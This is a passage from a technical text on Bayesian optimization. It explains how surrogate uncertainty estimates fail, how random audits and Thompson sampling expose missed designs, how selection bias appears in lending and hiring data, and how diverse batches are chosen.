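The formula works well if the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, because each new surprise adds about *s*² to *Q*, and *Q* grows in proportion to *n*. But Bull proves that for any single function of the required smoothness, *Q* stays below a fixed limit, so dividing by *n* pushes the estimate of *s* towards 0. Every predicted standard deviation shrinks with it, even in regions the campaign has never visited.

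Suppose *Q* has levelled off at 1 and the campaign is choosing between two designs. The first is in an unvisited region, with a prediction 1 below the best result so far and a standard deviation of *s*. The second is nearly a copy of the best design, with a prediction equal to the best result and a standard deviation of 1% of *s*.

| Measurements | Estimated *s* | Expected improvement, unvisited region | Expected improvement, near-copy |
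| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.00000001 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.10 | less than 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0004 |

After four measurements, the rule ranks the unvisited region above the near-copy, but after nine it ranks the near-copy higher. If *s* had stayed at 0.5, the unvisited region would still rank higher.

Bull uses this effect to construct a smooth function whose best value the search never finds. Bull's search minimizes the function, so the version below reverses the sign and maximizes it.

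1. Most of the space is a plateau with a value of 1. There is also a basin with a value of 0, placed where the starting designs are unlikely to land.
2. The search may measure the basin a few times. If it kept going back, the surrogate would become ever more certain that the basin is worse than the plateau. As *s* shrinks, expected improvement in the basin falls exponentially with *n*, while on the plateau it falls only like a power of *n*. The search therefore leaves the basin for good.
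3. Because the basin gets only a limited number of measurements, it contains a small area that the search will almost certainly never measure. Bull adds a smooth spike there, which rises to 2.
4. As with the narrow dip described earlier, no measurement touches the spike, so the campaign reports a best value of 1 forever.

A Gaussian process has probability zero of producing a function with such flat stretches. Bull considers this a reason to trust the model less rather than to dismiss the example, because the function is a reasonable one to optimize. Flat stretches also occur in standard tests. In De Ath's comparison, expected improvement settled on the lower peak of the mostly flat WangFreitas function, possibly for a similar reason.

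### Bull's repair and its price

Bull fixes this by not dividing by *n*, so *s*² = *Q*. Since *Q* never falls, *s* can't shrink. In the example above, *s* stays at 1, and expected improvement is 0.083 in the unvisited region and 0.004 for the near-copy, however long the campaign runs.

The choice comes from Bull's regret bound, which contains a factor that depends on *L*/*s*, where *L* is the square root of the limit on *Q*. The factor is 13 if *s* equals *L*, 237 if *s* is half of *L*, and about 94 million if it is a fifth of *L*. The usual estimate makes *L*/*s* at least √*n*, so the factor reaches about 94 million by the 25th measurement. Setting *s* equal to *L* keeps the bound small, and √*Q* is the best available estimate of *L*.

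With the repaired estimate, the search converges at the same rate as with a fixed prior, as long as it spreads its measurements over the space while all results are identical. But no fixed number of measurements is enough for this rate to take hold on every function, because the data can look almost flat while a spike lies in an unvisited region. Bull also proves that replacing a small share of the picks with random designs gives good worst-case rates under either estimate.

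If the model is right and the function does behave like a draw from the Gaussian process, *Q* grows in proportion to *n*. After 100 measurements, the repaired *s* would then be about ten times too large, and the campaign would explore far too much.

Most later theory still assumes a suitable prior. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, prove convergence rates for noisy measurements when the function is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process. Their error measure compares the best noisy result with the true optimum, so a lucky result from a mediocre design can make the error small. The convergence rates therefore guarantee less about the quality of the design the campaign ends up with.

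### Understated uncertainty at the chosen designs

An uncertainty estimate can also be too small from the start. Xie (2026), in *Adapting Nonstationary Multi-Output Gaussian Processes to Bayesian Optimization*, tested a Gaussian process surrogate whose kernel lets similarity vary across the design space, on a problem with ten variables and two objectives. The acquisition rule chose 300 designs, and Xie recorded the surrogate's prediction for each one before measuring it. The surrogate's 90% intervals contained only 3.7% of the true values. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the predicted standard deviations would have been about 35 times too small.

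More flexibility made the problem worse. On 12 test problems, a version with four kernel components fitted its training data more closely than a version with two, but its average error across the rest of the space was higher (1.15 against 0.82). It also overestimated the most promising candidates by more.

Xie's corrected method changes the surrogate and the search in several ways:

- It simplifies the kernel and shares its components between the two objectives.
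- It averages the recent errors at chosen designs, with less weight on older ones, and shifts new predictions by that amount.
- It widens the predicted uncertainty when past intervals were too narrow, but caps the widening so that the rule doesn't explore too much.
- It searches mostly near the best designs found so far, with occasional searches of the whole space. An unrestricted search had tended to pick designs far from the data and at the limits of the allowed settings.

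The complete method had the best average rank of the nine methods on final results, but tests of its parts show less benefit from the error correction. Restricting the search and estimating errors separately for local and global searches together raised the average final score from 0.459 to 0.590. Pooling the two error estimates then cut the median bias at chosen designs from 0.197 to 0.079, but the final score fell to 0.582. Xie didn't test the wider uncertainty separately, so its contribution is unknown.

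Correcting errors at chosen designs also does little for designs that the model underrates. The correction shifts every candidate in a given type of search by the same amount, so an underrated design stays as far below an overrated one as before.

The uncertainty estimate can also be too large. In *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), a study of searches for neural networks that suit particular hardware, Gaussian process intervals contained about 99% of the results at the points the search visited, whatever coverage level the researchers requested. The intervals were much wider than the surrogate's errors justified.

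### Designs that the features cannot tell apart

Related faults had appeared earlier in molecule search. In *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design*, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2024) suspected three causes for an earlier program's poor results on PMO, a benchmark of 23 molecule-design tasks.

The program estimated the prior standard deviation from the starting molecules, most of which had poor scores. This probably made the estimate too small, so the surrogate predicted little gain from exploring. The program also described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of which chemical fragments were present but not how many times, so two chain-like hydrocarbons of different lengths could have identical fingerprints. The search considered only about six candidates for each molecule it chose.

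Optimism can't help when two molecules have identical fingerprints. A Gaussian process over those fingerprints gives the two molecules a correlation of 1, so after an exact measurement of one, the predicted standard deviation for the other is 0. If the first molecule scores 5 and the second would score 9, the surrogate predicts 5 for the second, and no value of κ gives it a bonus.

Tripp and Hernández-Lobato set the prior standard deviation to 1, because all scores lie between 0 and 1. They also counted the fragments and proposed about 1,000 candidates for each choice. Their total score on the benchmark was 16.3, more than 3 points above the earlier program's. The best method in the original comparison scored 14.2. They made all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

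Compressed fingerprints sometimes store two different fragments in the same position, which makes molecules look more alike than they are. A follow-up study, *Hash Collisions in Molecular Fingerprints* (Virany and Tripp, 2025), compared compressed and exact fingerprints on five tasks that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Exact fingerprints improved the predictions slightly on all five tasks but gave no significant gain in optimization.

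This may be because the error was small. With a common fingerprint length, compression raised the average similarity between two molecules from 0.167 to 0.183. For a molecule with one measured neighbour, that increase would lower the predicted standard deviation by only 0.3%. The tasks may also have been too easy. Even on the hardest one, every version found a molecule in the top 0.1% within several hundred rounds.

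### Ensembles that share an error

Many campaigns replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately on the same task, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. This spread can only show errors on which the networks differ. Suppose five networks predict 2.5, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.5 for design C, whose true value is 9. The average is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.41. With κ = 2, C scores 3.8, well below the 7 of the best measured design. κ would have to be almost 10 for C to be measured. Adding more networks would give a more precise estimate of the spread, but it wouldn't reveal their shared error of 6.

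Networks that train on the same selected data with the same features are likely to share errors. Evidence from protein design is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared seven ways to estimate uncertainty on three sets of protein measurements. Ensembles were often among the most accurate models but also among the worst calibrated, meaning that their stated uncertainty didn't match how often they were wrong. For most methods, the predicted uncertainty had almost no relation to the size of the errors when the test proteins differed most from the training data.

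*Deciphering key factors of active learning performance in biomolecular design* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) was more favourable to ensembles, finding them the best calibrated of three methods on average across 14 DNA and protein datasets. However, the study drew its training and test sequences at random from the same data, so it doesn't show how ensembles behave on sequences unlike those they were trained on. It also compared ensembles with different alternatives from those in Greenman's study.

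### Whether better calibration improves campaigns

Some recent results favour calibration. *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) combines several local Gaussian processes and corrects their tendency to overstate uncertainty. Its calibrated version had the best average results on a set of test functions. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) reports that batches of circuits with better-calibrated predictions more often improved on the best result so far. This is an association, and better prediction overall may explain both the calibration and the improvements.

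Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, found no benefit from better calibration. They ran 15 surrogates on nine tasks, with 20 random starts each. On every task, surrogates with larger calibration errors tended to have lower regret, with correlations ranging from −0.08 to −0.88.

Poor calibration is unlikely to have caused the better results. Gaussian processes were among the best calibrated surrogates, but on the molecular tasks they ranked the promising candidates badly. Neural networks pretrained on approximate measurements ranked them much better. Because this comparison is between different surrogates, we can't tell from it whether better calibration would help any one of them.

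Calibration is averaged over many designs, which may be why its benefits are so uneven. A surrogate whose 90% intervals contain the true values of 900 out of 1,000 designs is perfectly calibrated at that level, but the 100 misses could include every design better than the best one the campaign has found.

The usual correction, multiplying every standard deviation by the same number, has exactly the same effect on GP-UCB as multiplying κ by that number. It can fix the average coverage, but it doesn't change which designs the surrogate ranks as most uncertain.

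### When optimism wastes the budget

Exploration does the most harm when the surrogate already ranks designs well. One of Lee's tasks was to find the best of 608 covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. Only two were within 1% of the optimum. Greedy selection with one of the neural networks ended with a regret of 0.88, while exploration based on the same network's uncertainty ended with a regret of 6.13 because it used scarce measurements on uncertain but unpromising crystals.

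On two other chemistry tasks, however, Thompson sampling beat greedy selection with all 11 neural-network surrogates. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of values from the surrogate's predictions and measures the best design in that draw. Zhi and colleagues found that it also had an advantage when the starting sequences were mostly poor, while greedy selection did well when good sequences were common or resembled each other.

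A bonus also doesn't help if the uncertainty is unrelated to the errors. None of the uncertainty-based rules in Greenman's optimization tests beat greedy selection, and one that combined an upper confidence bound with a neural network did worse than random choice.

These problems are harder with many variables. In the wing example, a wing unrelated to any measured wing scores 28 with κ = 2 and 32 with κ = 3. If the best wing so far has an L/D of 30, the rule favors unrelated wings once κ exceeds 2.5. A campaign with κ = 2 can therefore settle without measuring any of them, but one with κ = 3 can't settle while any remain. If changing any of the 38 settings from low to high is enough to make two wings unrelated, there are about 275 billion mutually unrelated wings, and a budget of 32 measurements is far too small to rule them out.

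Bull showed that for functions of smoothness ν in *d* variables, no rule can make the worst-case regret after *n* measurements shrink faster than *n*^(−ν/*d*). This is because the peak could be in any of 2*n* separate regions, and *n* measurements leave at least half of them unsampled. With ν = 2.5, halving the regret at this rate takes 4 times as many measurements for 5 variables and about 38,000 times as many for 38. A typical function is easier to optimize than the worst case, but a campaign on many variables still has to rely on the surrogate's predictions to exclude most of the space.

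An engineer can detect some bad uncertainty estimates during the campaign by storing each prediction before the measurement, as Xie did. If far fewer than 90% of the results fall inside the 90% intervals, the bonus is probably too small, and if nearly all of them do, it may be too large. This check covers only the designs the rule chose, so false lows among the rejected designs can go unnoticed.

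## Random measurements and audits

Checking the optimizer's own picks can't expose a false low, because the campaign's records would be the same if the low prediction were correct. In the six-design example, the surrogate predicts 3 for C, whose true value is 9. If C were really worth 3, the campaign would have made the same measurements and got the same results, so no calculation on those results can show whether it missed the best design. Holding back some records as a test set doesn't help, because the optimizer chose those designs too.

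Suppose an engineer now picks one of the three unmeasured designs at random and measures it. The choice ignores the surrogate's predictions, so C, E and F are equally likely. C and E are both better than B, the design the campaign settled on, so the measurement has a two-in-three chance of revealing the mistake. An *audit* is a set of such measurements made to test the surrogate.

### What an audit costs

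Audits need many measurements when good designs are rare. Suppose a share *p* of all designs are better than the campaign's best but rejected by the surrogate. The probability that *n* random measurements miss them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the audit needs about 3/*p* measurements for a 95% chance of finding at least one such design.

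| Share of designs that are good but rejected | Measurements for a 50% chance | Measurements for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

If a WingBench search used all 32 of its measurements on random wings, it would have a 95% chance of seeing a better one only if about 9% of wings were better.

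The 3/*p* formula assumes an infinite space, so it overstates how many measurements a short list needs. In Lee's task, only two of the 608 crystals were within 1% of the best, so the formula gives 912 measurements, more than the number of crystals. If no crystal is measured twice, 472 measurements are enough, which is still most of the list.

If none of 60 randomly chosen wings is better than the current best, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all possible wings are better. But 5% of the 275 billion high-low combinations is about 14 billion wings, so this is a weak reason to stop searching.

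When measurements are noisy, the best of 300 random results is probably too high, as is any result picked for being the highest. The engineer should measure that design again before deciding that the surrogate was wrong about it.

### Random picks during the campaign

*Epsilon-greedy selection* spreads the audit over the whole campaign. In each round, the optimizer measures a random design with probability ε and otherwise measures the design with the highest prediction. The mostly greedy rules that did well in De Ath's benchmark used ε = 0.1.

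With ε = 0.1, about 25 of a campaign's 250 measurements are random. If 1% of designs are good but rejected, the chance that at least one random measurement tests such a design is 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 measurements in total.

A random pick can help even if it doesn't hit an excellent design. If it lands on the slope of a good region and the result is better than predicted, the surrogate raises its predictions nearby, and the greedy picks can climb from there. The relevant *p* is then the share of designs from which the search would climb to something better, which can be much larger than the share of excellent designs when the good region is broad.

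Random picks also lose some successes. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 50%, greedy selection lost at least 0.02 successes per test on average. With ε = 0.1, half of the random tests go to the worse option, so once the learner knows which option is better, it loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per test. That is at most a quarter of the greedy loss, but it continues as long as ε stays the same. If ε shrinks as 1/*t*, where *t* is the round number, the loss per test fades and the random picks never stop entirely, but only about ten occur in the first 10,000 rounds.

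*Thompson sampling* also picks designs at random, but with probabilities that depend on the surrogate. With a Gaussian process, it draws one complete function at random from the posterior and measures the design with the best value under that function.

The chance of selecting a design is therefore the surrogate's estimate of the probability that it is the best. If C has a predicted mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the value drawn for C exceeds B's known value of 6 about 7% of the time. Selections spread across many designs while the surrogate is uncertain and concentrate on the designs it predicts are best as data accumulates.

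Do, Adebiyi and Zhang (2024) argue in *Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* that this randomness makes Thompson sampling weak at refining a good design. Their rule uses ordinary Thompson sampling with probability ε and otherwise an averaged version that favours exploitation. On two test functions and a problem of fitting the material properties of a steel beam, the mixture matched or beat the better of the two methods, but only with a suitable ε.

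An ensemble of networks allows a simpler version of Thompson sampling. Each candidate gets the score μ + zσ, where μ is the average of the networks' predictions, σ is their spread and z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The optimizer then measures the candidates with the highest scores. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) used this rule with ten networks on six small-molecule tasks and three protein tasks. In tests that removed one component of the system at a time, the rule gave the clearest gain of the methods for choosing which molecules to measure. When tested by itself, it improved the average of the top 10% of molecules more than the single best one. Other learned models supplied the measurements in these tasks, so the result is not evidence about errors in those models.

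Drawing a value separately for each design makes the optimizer favor large groups of similar designs too much. Suppose 1,000 near-copies of a wing have the same prediction and the same σ. Their true values are almost equal, but the highest of 1,000 separate draws is about 3.2σ above the prediction. Drawing one whole function from a suitable Gaussian process avoids this by giving the copies almost equal values.

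Thompson sampling fails when the surrogate's prediction is wrong and its uncertainty estimate is too small. The ensemble described earlier predicted 3.0 for C with a spread of 0.41, while the best measured value was 7, so the chance that a draw for C exceeds 7 is less than 1 in 10²¹. Epsilon-greedy selection with ε = 0.1 would still measure C about once in 60 rounds, because its random picks don't depend on the ensemble's predictions or uncertainty estimates. In a space of billions of designs, though, random picks protect only against mistakes that affect a sizeable share of the space.

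### Weighting the results, and where weighting fails

Measurements from an optimizer's campaign overrepresent the designs the surrogate rated highly. *Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting each result in inverse proportion to its chance of being in the data. A result with a 1% chance of being included counts 100 times, because it stands in for about 99 similar designs that nobody measured.

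Suppose a surrogate rates 100 designs high and 900 low. It overrates each high-rated design by 1 and underrates each low-rated design by 2, so its average error over all 1,000 designs is −1.7.

| Group | Designs | Chance of measurement | Expected results | Weight | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high | 100 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 2 | +1 |
| Rated low | 900 | 1 in 100 | 9 | 100 | −2 |

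A plain average of the 59 results gives an error of +0.54, which makes the surrogate seem slightly optimistic. The weighted sum is 50 × 2 × 1 − 9 × 100 × 2 = −1,700, and dividing it by 1,000 designs gives the correct average error of −1.7.

Now suppose the campaign never measures a design from the second group. The weighted sum is +100 and the estimate is +0.1, whether the surrogate underrates those 900 designs by 2, by 20 or not at all. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no results from that group to weight. Greedy selection causes this problem by giving every design except the top-ranked one a probability of zero. Thompson sampling gives every design some chance in principle, but a chance of 1 in 10²¹ is no better in practice.

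Error estimates can be unreliable when the probability of measuring some designs is small, even if it isn't zero. If each low-rated design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being measured, 41% of campaigns measure none of them and give an estimated error of about +0.1. Campaigns that measure exactly one give about −1.9. The estimates average −1.7 over many campaigns, but an engineer who runs only one may get an estimate far from that average.

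Calculating the weights also requires the selection probabilities. A program that makes the random choices can record them, but for decisions already made, analysts have to estimate them from the recorded features. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender whose staff reject people with court judgments for debt, although the scoring model approved them. If the data don't include those judgments, the estimated probabilities are wrong.

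### Loans that ignored the credit score

A lender's records have the same gap for the applicants it rejects. Kozodoi and colleagues got around it with unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain. Monedo had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, to get a sample of all applicants. The data cover 2013 to 2019, and a loan counts as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row.

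| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected after scoring | 18,047 | unknown |
| Accepted without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

The unscored loans are the only evidence about people the lender would normally reject, and they let us estimate how many of those people would have repaid. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants default, then 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would default and 16% to 27% would repay. The counts in the table can't be used to calculate the acceptance rate, because they would put it at 69%, and more than 100% of rejected applicants would then have to default. The estimate assumes that the three groups come from similar applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues didn't observe repayment for any of the 18,047 rejected applicants.

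A rejected applicant who would have repaid isn't necessarily a false low. If the model gives each person in a group a 20% chance of repaying and 20% of them would repay, the model is right, although the lender misses some good customers by rejecting them all. To show that the model underrates a group, the lender needs to make enough random loans in that group to compare the predicted and actual repayment rates.

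The audit was expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, roughly 530 more than if Monedo had made the same number of loans to applicants who passed its scoring.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrains its model on its own accepted loans for 500 rounds. Because they generated the applicants, they knew how every rejected one would have behaved. After testing the model on accepted loans, the lender expected a default rate of 1.4% among the applicants the model rated safest. The actual rate was 21% among the safest-rated 20% to 40% of a representative sample. Retraining improved the model, but across 100 simulations, the default rate among the loans it chose was still about 6 percentage points higher on average than for a model that could also learn from the rejected applicants.

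For training, they propose guessing the outcomes of some rejected applicants and adding them to the data. The method guesses both good and bad outcomes and never checks them, whereas Pseudo-Label Optimism makes only favourable guesses and then checks them by lending. In the simulation, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss. On the unscored loans, it cut the default rate among the applicants the model rated safest from 23.9% to 22.1%, while importance weighting cut it to 23.5%.

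In the simulation, labelling all the rejected applicants with guessed outcomes made the training data look like the whole population, but often produced a worse model than ignoring them. The best versions labelled between 3% and 9% of them. The guesses are least reliable for the applicants who differ most from past borrowers, who are also the ones the lender has most to learn about.

### Strict and lenient recruiters

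Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied how a large company chose applicants for first-round interviews in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They tested a greedy algorithm that ranked applicants by how likely they were to receive and accept an offer, and another that ranked them by an upper confidence bound on that likelihood. Both learned from the results of their picks.

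| Who selects | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The greedy algorithm selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters did, while the exploring algorithm selected more than twice as many as the recruiters. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the greedy algorithm's.

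The company never ran either algorithm, and nobody knows whether applicants who weren't interviewed would have been hired. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the hiring rates by importance weighting, which uses interviewed applicants to stand in for similar ones whom the recruiters rejected. This works if recruiters relied only on information in the data, which is plausible here because they saw much the same résumé information and didn't meet applicants before deciding whom to interview. But if recruiters never interviewed a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no one similar to stand in for them. The exploring algorithm had the same limit, because it could learn only from those of its picks whom the company had interviewed.

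The company assigned applicants at random to screeners of varying strictness, which allowed a partial audit. A lenient screener interviews some people whom a strict one would reject, so their outcomes can be observed. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the strict screeners weren't detecting quality that was missing from the data. Among applicants whose interview depended on which screener they got, those whom the exploring algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. There are still no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient screener would reject.

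Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the same company makes the hiring decision. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of those hired. Both measures were more closely related to the algorithms' scores than to the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters.

### Counting errors when every answer is known

In a fully measured set of designs, a researcher can count the false lows directly. In the solar-cell study's test set, about 27 better molecules remained when the greedy search stalled. For each one, either the surrogate had underrated it or the search had never proposed it, and the ranking alone doesn't show how many belong to each group.

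A benchmark from structural engineering gives a cleaner count of what a surrogate misses, which in this case is a hazard. Engineers want to estimate the probability that a structure will fail, given the variation in its loads and materials. They train a Gaussian process surrogate on a limited number of simulations to separate safe states from failing ones, then draw a million or more random states and count how many it predicts will fail. A structure may have several *failure modes*, or ways to fail, each in its own region of the space. If the surrogate never learns one of these regions, it counts the failing states there as safe, and the estimated failure probability is too low.

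In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) tested methods for choosing which simulations to run, using four artificial problems with 2 to 100 variables. Each problem had four failure modes with known probabilities, so Yeh could check which ones the surrogate had learned. Yeh counted a mode as learned if its estimated probability was between half and twice the true value.

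A run stopped when the surrogate's estimate of its own relative error was at most 2% in two consecutive rounds, or when it reached a limit of between 120 and 1,100 simulations, depending on the problem. The error estimate adds up, over all the random states, the probability that the surrogate has misclassified that state as safe or failing. A state predicted to be safe by a margin of six standard deviations adds only about one billionth, so a failure region that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe by a wide margin hardly affects the estimate.

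| How the run ended | At least one mode not learned | All four modes learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The error estimate was low enough | 17 | 470 |
| The run reached the simulation limit | 181 | 992 |
| Total | 198 | 1,462 |

All 198 runs with an unlearned mode underestimated the failure probability. The stopping rule accepted 17 of them (3.5% of all accepted runs), with estimates 11% to 62% too low. These came from only seven combinations of problem and random starting data, so they aren't 17 independent failures. The other 181 ran out of simulations, so the engineer at least knows that their estimates aren't reliable.

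All 198 estimates were too low, but this is less surprising because Yeh grouped the runs by whether a mode's estimate was far off, and the estimate for every mode that failed this test was less than half the true probability. Such a run could have reached the right total only if the surrogate had overestimated the other modes by enough to compensate. It overestimated them in 35 of the 190 runs where it had learned at least one mode, but by no more than 6.5%.

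On the three problems with 2 or 20 variables, a gradient-based search that chose one state at a time to simulate left at least one failure mode unsampled in 45 of 60 runs, compared with 5 of 60 for a method that chose from a fixed list of random states. Yeh recommends choosing from random lists and checking how well the selected states cover the space, but the study doesn't test such checks. It also doesn't show how often surrogates miss failure modes in real structures, where nobody knows the modes in advance.

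An audit with ordinary random states would need about 13,000 simulations to find the rarest mode in the 100-variable problem, far above the limit of 1,100. The 3/*p* rule gives this figure because the mode occurs when one variable falls more than 3.5 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.00023. If the engineer instead drew every variable with twice its usual standard deviation, the probability would rise to 4%, and 74 simulations would give a 95% chance of finding the mode.

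Importance weighting could then convert the exaggerated sample into an estimate of the failure probability. But with 100 variables, each state's weight is the product of 100 ratios, so a few states would dominate the total and make the estimate useless. On a real structure, the wider draws may also produce mostly extreme combinations of loads that would almost never occur. The engineer can still add the failing states to the training data, so that the surrogate learns about a region it had wrongly classed as safe.

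## Diverse batches and quality-diversity search

Random picks protect a campaign by ignoring the surrogate, but they are inefficient in a large design space because most random designs are poor. A campaign can instead keep using the surrogate's predictions but avoid using all its measurements on one cluster of similar designs. It can do this within a single round, by choosing designs that differ from each other, or throughout the campaign, by comparing designs only with others of their own type.

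### Why the top of the list repeats itself

Many campaigns measure a batch of designs in each round. A laboratory robot can test a plate of mixtures in about the time it needs for one mixture, and a computing cluster can simulate many wings at once. The simplest way to fill a batch is *top-k selection*, which scores every candidate separately and takes the *k* with the highest scores. Wille, Schütz and Strieth-Kalthoff (2026) used it in the main benchmark of *Domain-Adapted Molecular Language Models for Efficient Search of Make-on-Demand Libraries*, with batches of 50 or 1,000 molecules from libraries of about 180,000 to 2.3 million.

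The top of such a list is often full of near-duplicates because a smooth surrogate gives similar designs similar predictions. Suppose the surrogate's highest peak is 33 and its next highest is 32. A search over 38 variables can generate any number of wings on the first peak with predictions above 32, and all of them rank ahead of every wing on the second. If the surrogate's prediction is too high for one wing on the first peak, it is probably too high for the others too.

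Suppose the best measured wing has an L/D of 30. The surrogate predicts 32 for wing P, 32 for its near-copy P′ and 31 for an unrelated wing Q. Each prediction is equally likely to be 3 too low or 3 too high. P and P′ have the same error, and Q's error is independent of theirs. The table shows how much the better wing in each pair would improve on 30.

| True value of P and P′ | True value of Q | Improvement from P and P′ | Improvement from P and Q |
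| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| 29 | 34 | 0 | 4 |
| 29 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Taken separately, P and P′ each have an expected improvement of 2.5 and Q has 2, so top-k selection picks P and P′ to measure. That batch fails half the time, while a batch of P and Q fails a quarter of the time.

Designs usually share only part of their error. If two designs have the same prediction, and their errors are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation *r*, the better of the two true values averages σ√((1 − *r*)/π) above the prediction. This is 0.56σ for unrelated designs, 0.18σ at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.06σ at 0.99. The same 0.56σ appeared as the average disappointment in the optimizer's curse, but here it is a gain because the engineer measures both designs before choosing between them.

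The gain is large enough to justify choosing a design with a lower prediction. An unrelated design is as useful a partner for P as a near-copy with a correlation of 0.95, even if its prediction is 1.36σ lower than the near-copy's.

### Scoring a batch as a whole

*Batch expected improvement* is the average amount by which a batch's best design should beat the best value so far, counting zero if none does. The average in the last row of the table is an example. With a Gaussian process, the calculation uses the joint distribution of the values of all the designs in the batch, so near-copies add little to the score.

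Choosing a batch jointly is computationally difficult because ten wings with 38 variables each require a search over 380 variables. González, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization*, describe such joint methods as well founded in theory but say they scale poorly to many variables or large batches.

Filling the batch one design at a time takes less computation. A Gaussian process's standard deviation doesn't depend on the measured values, so a program can update it after choosing each design, before any results arrive. Suppose P, P′ and Q have predicted standard deviations of 3, and the exploration bonus is two standard deviations. P and P′ score 38 and Q scores 37. If P and P′ have a correlation of 0.95, adding P to the batch lowers the standard deviation for P′ to 0.94 and its score to 33.9, so the program picks Q next.

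This works only if the score includes uncertainty. Greedy selection would still choose P′, because the predicted means don't change until results arrive. The method also understates the surrogate's uncertainty. Kathuria, Deshpande and Kohli (2016) explain in *Batched Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization via Determinantal Point Processes* that the confidence bounds shrink too quickly as the batch fills, and that the usual fixes weaken the regret guarantee.

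*Local penalization*, which González and colleagues introduced, lowers the scores around each design already in the batch. It assumes a limit *L* on how much the value can change per unit of distance between designs. If the best possible value is *M*, a design with value *f* must be at least (*M* − *f*)/*L* away from the best design. The program doesn't know *f* yet, so it multiplies the score of every candidate at distance *d* from the chosen design by

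Φ((*Ld* − (*M* − *μ*))/σ)

where *μ* and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the chosen design. The factor is the probability that a candidate lies outside the zone where the best design can't be.

Suppose *L* is 5, *M* is 34 and the chosen wing has a predicted L/D of 32 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected radius of the zone is then 0.4. The factor is 0.02 at the chosen wing, 0.5 at a distance of 0.4 and 0.98 at 0.8. The program picks the candidate with the highest reduced score, reduces the scores around it, and repeats until the batch is full.

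The program has to estimate *L* and *M*. González and colleagues take *L* from the steepest slope of the surrogate's predicted mean and *M* from the highest predicted or measured value. If the surrogate has missed a steep peak, *L* is too small, which makes the zones too wide and can suppress good designs close to the chosen ones. Kathuria and colleagues call a single slope limit too coarse an assumption and note that nobody has worked out how errors in estimating that limit affect the results.

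González and colleagues tested the method on simulated functions, an algorithm-tuning problem and a laboratory experiment. It matched or beat other batch methods at approaching the maximum, and it outperformed them per second of computing. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) describes its use in a simulation study for the FLUTE linear accelerator, where it beat a genetic algorithm. That comparison doesn't show whether penalization was better than another batch rule.

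### The determinant as a measure of variety

A *determinantal point process* chooses whole sets of designs at random, with a higher probability for sets whose members differ. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of its covariance matrix. For two designs with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *r*, the matrix has *s*₁² and *s*₂² on its diagonal and *r s*₁*s*₂ in the other two positions. Its determinant is

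*s*₁²*s*₂² − (*r s*₁*s*₂)² = *s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²)

If P, P′ and Q all have a standard deviation of 1, the determinant is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 for P and P′, and 1 for either of the other pairs. The determinantal process therefore picks the near-copies with a probability of 0.0975/2.0975, or 4.6%, compared with a third if the pair were picked uniformly at random.

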